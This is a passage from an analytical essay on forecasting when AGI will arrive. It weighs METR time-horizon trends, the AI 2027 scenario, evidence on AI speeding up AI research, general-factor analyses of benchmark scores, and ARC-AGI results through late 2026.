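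Cotra, who works at METR, made this sort of forecast in January 2026. She guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later she expected more than 100 hours, because a model had covered half the distance to 24 hours within a month of the forecast. When a trend is exponential, ten months is long enough for a small error in *d* to produce a large error in the forecast.

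A month-long horizon is harder to interpret. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging task among several people, but a month-long project often breaks down into pieces that a team can do in parallel. If long projects were just sets of shorter tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work through projects of any size. She thinks that splitting projects up this way probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, but that it may work for a surprising number of software projects.

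This idea also supports forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 131 days, an endless series of doublings takes 131 / 0.1 = 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years. The horizon becomes infinite on that date, whatever its starting length. An infinite horizon is conceivable, because a person who can run a ten-year project may need few new skills to run a twenty-year one. But the date depends almost entirely on the assumed 10%, which is hard to estimate from noisy data.

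### Programming as a sample and as a cause

None of these dates is a date for AGI. Forecasters connect the two in one of two ways.

Some people take AI's improvement in software as a sign of improvement in other work, which assumes that software is reasonably typical of intellectual work. METR's tasks are not very typical, because a program can check the results. METR has also found exponential trends in other domains, but with very different time horizons.

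Others treat programming as a cause of further AI progress, much as Patel treats mathematics. On this view, software need not be typical of other tasks, as long as AI that writes it speeds up AI research. That would happen only if programming is a large part of what limits the research, or if AI also becomes good at the other parts.

Poor results on legal work, for example, would be evidence against treating programming as a sample of what AI can do, but would hardly affect the argument that better AI programming speeds up AI progress. It would seriously weaken that argument if AI companies handed most of their coding to AI and their models still didn't improve any faster, even if the models were very good at coding.

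### Benchmarks, gaps and AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that treats AI programming as a cause of further AI progress. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, then the rest of AI research, and becomes superintelligent around the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was a likely year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

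One of the two methods behind their dates is the "benchmarks and gaps" argument. They started with RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning tasks that take people about eight hours, and extrapolated AI scores until they matched those of the best people. Such an AI would still fall short of a superhuman programmer, so they listed the remaining gaps, which included handling longer tasks and larger codebases, working without ready-made feedback, and doing all this cheaply and quickly. They estimated how long each gap would take to close, added time for gaps they hadn't thought of, and shortened the total because AI would be helping with the research.

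This method is more careful than inferring AGI directly from a high benchmark score, because it includes estimates of how long it will take to close the gaps that the benchmark leaves out. However, these estimates are guesses. Suppose six gaps take four months each, one after another, or two years in total. If AI help doubles the speed of research, they take one year. But a single overlooked gap that would take five years at normal speed adds two and a half years even after the doubling, more than all the listed gaps together. Hanson's respondents had the same difficulty when they estimated the distance left in their fields.

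By August 2025 the forecast seemed too fast. In tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, commenters compared GPT-5 with the curve in *AI 2027*, which one of them read as showing an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and no model came close to four hours before the year ended. Another commenter noted that AI scored about 75% on a standard programming benchmark, below the 85% forecast in the scenario for the end of August. In December 2025 the forecasters published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later, mainly because they now expected AI to help less along the way.

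Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put a 50% chance on it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

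Lifland and colleagues' largest single reason was the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, which is about $2^{0.8}$. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range.

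Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure as high as 1.7 by November. They responded partly by keeping only the runs of the model that matched it, which moved the median date for the superhuman researcher to February 2027. But a model that gave such low odds to what happened might also be wrong about what comes next. They looked for the reason for the mismatch and couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods draw on the METR assessment or on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

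Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it might help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Messy tasks and experienced developers

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success on the messier half rose about as fast as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau. This is good evidence against the view that messy work will stay out of reach, though a program could score even the messiest of these tasks. METR reports that performance drops substantially when a person judges the whole result instead.

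METR's November update included open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An automated AI researcher would have to do work like designing evaluations, so the models' failure to design useful ones counts against both readings of the trend, at least for now.

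METR had already found a large gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. In early 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

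Two differences help explain why the trial seems to contradict the horizon chart, which shows that models of the time could already do many tasks of close to an hour. The chart measures tasks by how long they take newcomers, while the developers in the trial were maintainers, who work many times faster on code they know. They also had to meet their projects' standards for style and documentation, which automatic tests don't cover.

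METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, and their interval also included zero. By then some developers refused to join a study that made them do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted it, so METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than it had measured. The 19% slowdown in the first trial therefore describes AI in 2026 poorly. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because several estimates of how much AI speeds up research rely on asking researchers.

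*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, so its success rate halves each time the task grows by the length of its horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR's curve puts that limit at three or four minutes. An employer who can't check the result may care more about how long a task the agent can complete reliably than about its 12-hour horizon.

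### Task lengths inside the companies

Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use agents, Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart has misled people about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities. METR's tasks are too easy for the newest models, so forecasters estimate those models' time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. At an 80% success rate, these estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's.

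The best model available on September 1 is estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's agents would have reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. They completed longer tasks at a lower success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models (inference).

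Naam's critics have replied that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could have a large effect. If 15% of the tasks researchers give agents can't be done, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve where the 80% horizon is normally a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon. The impossible tasks alone would therefore cut the measured 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, with no difference in the agent, but a gap of six or seven times would remain.

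A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at 131 days each. Even if the gap is real, then, it would not put AGI far off if work inside the companies improved as fast as benchmark scores. Naam's claim about growth is therefore the more damaging one. He says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening. If he is right, the forecast date for AGI would have to move back by more than five doublings.

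Four months of data from one company can't settle this, particularly since researchers choose the tasks and give agents harder work as the agents improve. A two-hour task in October may be harder than a two-hour task in June. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of the company's two reports, says OpenAI's agents are handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. It also says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is hard to reconcile with a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, unless "well-defined" excludes much of what researchers do.

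### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Faster coding speeds up research only in proportion to how much of the research is coding. If coding takes up a share *c* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

If coding is half the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the work as a whole gets done 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the work would get done twice as fast. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress at Anthropic to AI. For faster coding alone to explain this, coding would have to account for at least 41% of what limits progress. Otherwise, AI would have to help with other parts too. They note that speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

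Evidence from outside the AI companies is mixed. In August, METR (2026) looked for faster progress in public records of discovery. It found clear changes in the rate at which people find software vulnerabilities and prove mathematical results, but none in algorithmic optimization, even though language models contributed to some of the records in this area. METR called this a puzzle. Algorithmic optimization includes contests to train a small language model with nanoGPT or an image recognizer as quickly as possible. Such contests are close to the work that AI companies want to automate, and they have the automatic scoring that suits AI best.

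The most direct evidence against the causal reading comes from Google DeepMind. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it adds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Partial automation may save little time. If people still had to steer or contribute to 88% of code changes, and those changes took as long as before while the other 12% took no human time, engineers would get through only 14% more changes. The gain would be larger if steering an agent took less time than writing the code. Any gain at Google was too small to change the steady rate at which the company's internal index of capability had risen. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

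Six weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He said this in a *Financial Times* interview published on November 29, which Faisal (2026) summarizes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs without people.

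Both accounts may be accurate. The report covers the period up to Argon, and the interview also covers three later models, so AI's contribution may have grown. AI help can also be a major factor without accelerating progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs more effort every year to stay on its trend, and AI may now be supplying the extra effort. The trend would look unchanged, although it would have slowed without AI.

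People writing a safety report have to say whether a model has crossed thresholds that would require stronger precautions, which gives them some reason to find that it hasn't. A chief executive talking to a financial newspaper has a reason to make the technology sound impressive. The report's claim is more useful for forecasting because it refers to a measured index, whereas "major factor" could mean a tenth of the gain or most of it.

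Anthropic's doubling and Google's steady line could also both be right, since Anthropic may have automated more of its research or may be working on problems where automation helps more. A forecaster who relies on programming as a cause needs the acceleration to spread beyond one company or to continue at that company alone. Google's October report is good evidence that it had not spread by then. The capability index for the models after Argon would test this better than another interview, provided Google also reports how much computing power each model took.

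## Whether progress in one ability comes with progress in others

Anyone who takes programming as a sample of what AI can do assumes that AI gets better at other work as it gets better at programming. Comparing models' scores across tasks can test this assumption more directly than any single milestone can. A gain in one ability is evidence about the others if the models that do best at programming also do best at law and mathematics, but not if scores on different tasks vary independently.

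Psychologists have studied how mental abilities correlate in people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a *general factor*, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

### Extracting a general factor

The method is easiest to follow with a small table. These five models and their scores are invented.

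| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (exactly together). Every pair of benchmarks in the table has a correlation of 0.7. The next step is to put the benchmarks on the same scale and find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. Here the three weights are equal, so the component ranks the models by their average score. When *k* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, and *r* isn't negative, the component captures this share of the variation:

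$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

For the table this is (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the difference between B, C and D, which have the same average but different strengths. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the figure would be a third instead of 80%. Factor analysis, a related method, is also used to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so percentages from studies that use different methods aren't strictly comparable.

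The calculation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If someone divided every law score by ten, the correlations and the 80% would stay the same, but the best model would get 9% in law. A strong general factor therefore means that the same models tend to score highest on every test, even if none of them is good at everything.

### General factors in language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared 591 models, left after removing near-copies from 3,862 in a public repository, on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, while in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

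Some of the difference arises because random error weakened the correlations less than it does in people, since models don't get tired or distracted and several of the tests had over a thousand questions. None of the tests covered spatial ability, which probably made the factor look stronger than it would with a broader set of tests. Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence because of this gap, and they left open whether the models show intelligence or only learned expertise.

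Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three captured about 97%. Using these components and data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two sets of agent tasks. Programming skill mattered most in these predictions. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), their method also predicts better than the usual ones, which rely on a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

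This is good evidence that scores on narrow tests can help predict performance on broader tasks. But the agent tasks were benchmarks too, and GPT-4 was only one generation ahead of the models used to make the prediction.

Later studies found the same pattern with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across 156 models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a very strong factor in a much smaller sample. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a weaker one.

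| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

Epoch AI's benchmarks were the most varied. They included video, computer use and a factory-building game, and this variety probably explains much of the lower figure. The number of factors also depends on the tests. A 2023 study by Burnell and others found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while Ilić found one. The *ADELE technical blog* treats this conflict as a sign that researchers don't yet have a set of tests broad enough for the method.

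### A common scale for capability

If one factor dominates, it makes sense to give each model a single number. But benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so old and new models have rarely been tested on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium benchmark and a hard one. The medium benchmark shows how much the two models differ in ability, and their other scores then show how much the easy and hard benchmarks differ in difficulty.

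This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the ECI that Naam's critics argued about. It fits a curve for each benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

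Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. At a correlation of 0.68, one ranking accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other (0.68 squared). A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to its rank in programming.

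The index is good for comparing models but much less useful for measuring the distance to AGI. It has no maximum, and nobody knows which value AGI would have, so anyone who extends a straight line on the index to AGI has to guess where to stop. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The spacing between values on the index depends on the statistical model.

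### Why scores rise together

Scores on different tasks can be highly correlated across models even if getting better at one task does nothing for another. One reason is that the models may have been released at different times. Suppose A is the oldest model in the invented table and E is the newest. A does badly on every benchmark and E does well on all of them. Without these two models, the correlation between each pair of benchmarks falls from 0.7 to −0.5, and the general factor disappears. Epoch AI gives the same warning about real data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

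Krakauer tried to correct for this by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time. Release dates accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. After the correction, the first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation, compared with 90% before. A model that scored above the trend for its release date on one test usually did so on the others too, so time can't fully explain why scores rise together, at least for those 19 models.

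Krakauer also thinks that the factor has weakened as models specialize. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but 64% among four models released since September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. Four sets of scores can differ in at most three independent ways, so the factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The newer models are also close to the maximum on some of these tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

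Arithmetic largely explains another of Krakauer's findings, that most correlations between the five benchmarks are negative once the general factor is removed. The average correlation is then −0.24, which Krakauer reads as specialization beneath the surface. Removing the general factor subtracts something close to each model's average score, so the remaining scores roughly cancel out for each model. With five benchmarks, that alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The pairs of tests that still go together are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

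A second reason is that AI companies train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, and larger models tend to do better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Psychologists have argued about a similar problem since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. We therefore can't tell from a general factor whether intelligence depends on one insight or thousands of parts.

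The third reason is that developers want their models to do well at everything. Rich countries tend to win more Olympic medals in both swimming and cycling, but coaching swimmers doesn't make cyclists faster. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability drives performance on all tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, companies have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want them all.

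Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. A second component, on the edge of statistical significance, separated models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The weakness didn't last, since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis about a year later, but that fits either world because Anthropic may have trained Claude for mathematics in the meantime.

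In both worlds, a forecaster can expect progress on tasks that companies are already working on, as long as funding continues. For work that nobody has trained a model to do, AI would still improve in a deep world, but in a contingent one, as Epoch AI puts it, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for."

A fourth reason is that researchers prefer tasks that a program can score easily, and these may have more in common with one another than with the rest of human work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes its own 75% partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Also, if every model gets zero on a test, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, so correlating those two models' scores could not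 have shown whether progress in other abilities was bringing that one closer.

### Time horizons outside software

Correlations between abilities don't show how strong each ability is, so a measure of level is also useful. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies one such measure, the 50% time horizon, to other kinds of work. METR used nine existing benchmarks and a different method for Tesla's driver-assistance software.

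| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter, so roughly 1 to 2.5 minutes | Similar to software |
| Driving (Tesla) | No comparable figure | About 20 months |

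METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. If a model's horizon is 50 times shorter on computer use than on software, it is 5.6 doublings behind, which is almost two years at four months per doubling. This matches METR's own estimate of the lag. As long as both horizons keep doubling every four months, the lag and the ratio stay the same. When AI reached a month-long horizon in software (167 working hours), its horizon in computer use would be about 3.3 hours. At the slower rate for driving, a fiftyfold improvement would take more than nine years.

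Readers could fairly conclude from this both that progress in software is a sign of progress in computer use and that a long horizon in software doesn't mean a long horizon elsewhere. Estimating when AGI will arrive requires knowing the horizon and growth rate for the slowest necessary ability, but METR had few domains with short horizons to study.

The figures are rough. For many of the benchmarks, nobody had timed people on the tasks, so METR estimated the times. In one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined, so the short time horizon may partly reflect clumsy tools. In video understanding, the length of the video had so little to do with difficulty that a time horizon made no sense. METR also points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks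 mostly don't test.

By September 2026 METR had not replaced the comparison, and its main page on time horizons still referred to it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI systems have improved at using computers. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on everyday computer tasks that people finish in about two minutes, while people scored about 73%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra led the field in using computers and browsers, but this only compares Astra with other models and doesn't show how long a task it can handle.

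### Moravec's paradox and office work

Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it is easier to make a computer do well on intelligence tests than to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve. People therefore find reasoning hard, but it need not be hard for a machine.

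The contrast is sharper in 2026 than it was in 1988. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Erdil's laundry-folding robot is still a forecast. A shortage of data is a simpler explanation than evolution. The internet contains a great deal of writing about mathematics but almost no records of what a hand feels when it picks up a wet plate. If this shortage is the main cause, companies may be able to fix it by collecting data from robots, and the gap could close faster than Moravec's explanation suggests.

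The paradox may also come partly from the examples people choose. Nobody finds it striking that computers are good at tasks people find easy, such as remembering a phone number, or bad at tasks people also find hard. The paradox does show that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. If AGI means the full range of intellectual work, a machine could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

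Results on office work depend heavily on the form of the test. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in which professionals compare a model's work with an expert's. The best model's work was at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. A month later the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, such as architectural plans and product videos. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while the freelance projects were longer and often needed several kinds of software.

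Both results are more than a year old, and today's models are much stronger. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles the most demanding professional work, but according to EconoTimes (2026), the company reported no GDPval result for it. It is therefore unclear whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to find abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the nonprofit that runs the tests, emphasizes that the puzzles stay hard for AI but easy for people. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public, though Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles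 Heel* reports that the average person scored only 66%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a version made of small interactive games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by exploring. People could solve every game, but Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reported that no leading model had reached 1% when the games came out in March 2026.

Scores on all three versions stayed low for a while and then rose quickly.

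| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% in 2020 (GPT-3), 5% in 2024 (GPT-4o) | 75.7% in December 2024 (o3), 98.5% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% in May 2025 (o3) | 95.8% in November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra), 70.3% in November (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's reaction to the jump on the first test: "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." The 70.3% comes from ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He also reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same setup.

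The low early scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks are weak evidence of how far away AGI is, because the designers looked for tasks that current AI couldn't do, whereas ordinary benchmarks lean toward what AI is good at. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and AGI and calls that gap a moving target by definition. The speed at which AI catches up on each version is more informative. On the third, AI went from scoring almost nothing to mostly catching up in about six months.

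A model can be very good at mathematics and still do badly at the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise at how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did, since the model had solved an open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. It scored 7.8% on the standard setup, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI changed the settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized older material, the score tripled. Part of the apparent gap in ability therefore came from how the test handled memory.

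The choice of setup matters even more for GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% on a setup that used OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for relying on the higher number. A fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol uses the standard setup for both models, and the score still rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in two months.

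Scores on one ARC test are also a poor guide to scores on the next.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

These figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which mixes the two setups, so part of the difference in the last column may be due to the setup. Even so, Sonnet and Inkling score almost the same on the first two tests and differ by 70 points on the third. Nobody could have predicted the third column from the first two alone, although the same people designed all three tests to measure closely related abilities.

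Chollet thinks AI systems can get high scores through preparation for the test, without general intelligence. In a *Fast Company* interview quoted in a forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he says that AI companies prepared for the earlier test by "trying to guess in advance every possible task", and he expects the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3 at greater expense. The public ARC-AGI-3 contest gives this view some support. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 72.56% with a program that anyone can run offline. The contest and the leaderboard may use different games, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But if a system built for the contest can score that high, a high score doesn't require the breadth of a leading language model.

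ARC Prize, however, calls Astra's performance meaningful progress toward generalization. Chollet and ARC Prize define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so they count how many actions a player needs. They had tested about 500 members of the public and expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after it could finish the games. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for keeping track of each game.

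Efficiency in actions does not imply low cost. The standard run cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. ARC Prize also does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world lacks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of companies' claims about language models, agrees that the advance looks real but expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

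The tests are therefore better for ruling out AGI than for confirming it. In March 2026, models failed games that ordinary people could solve, which showed that the models couldn't learn every skill a human can. By November, the games were much weaker evidence against AGI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which will be harder to score because nobody can specify in advance what counts as success.
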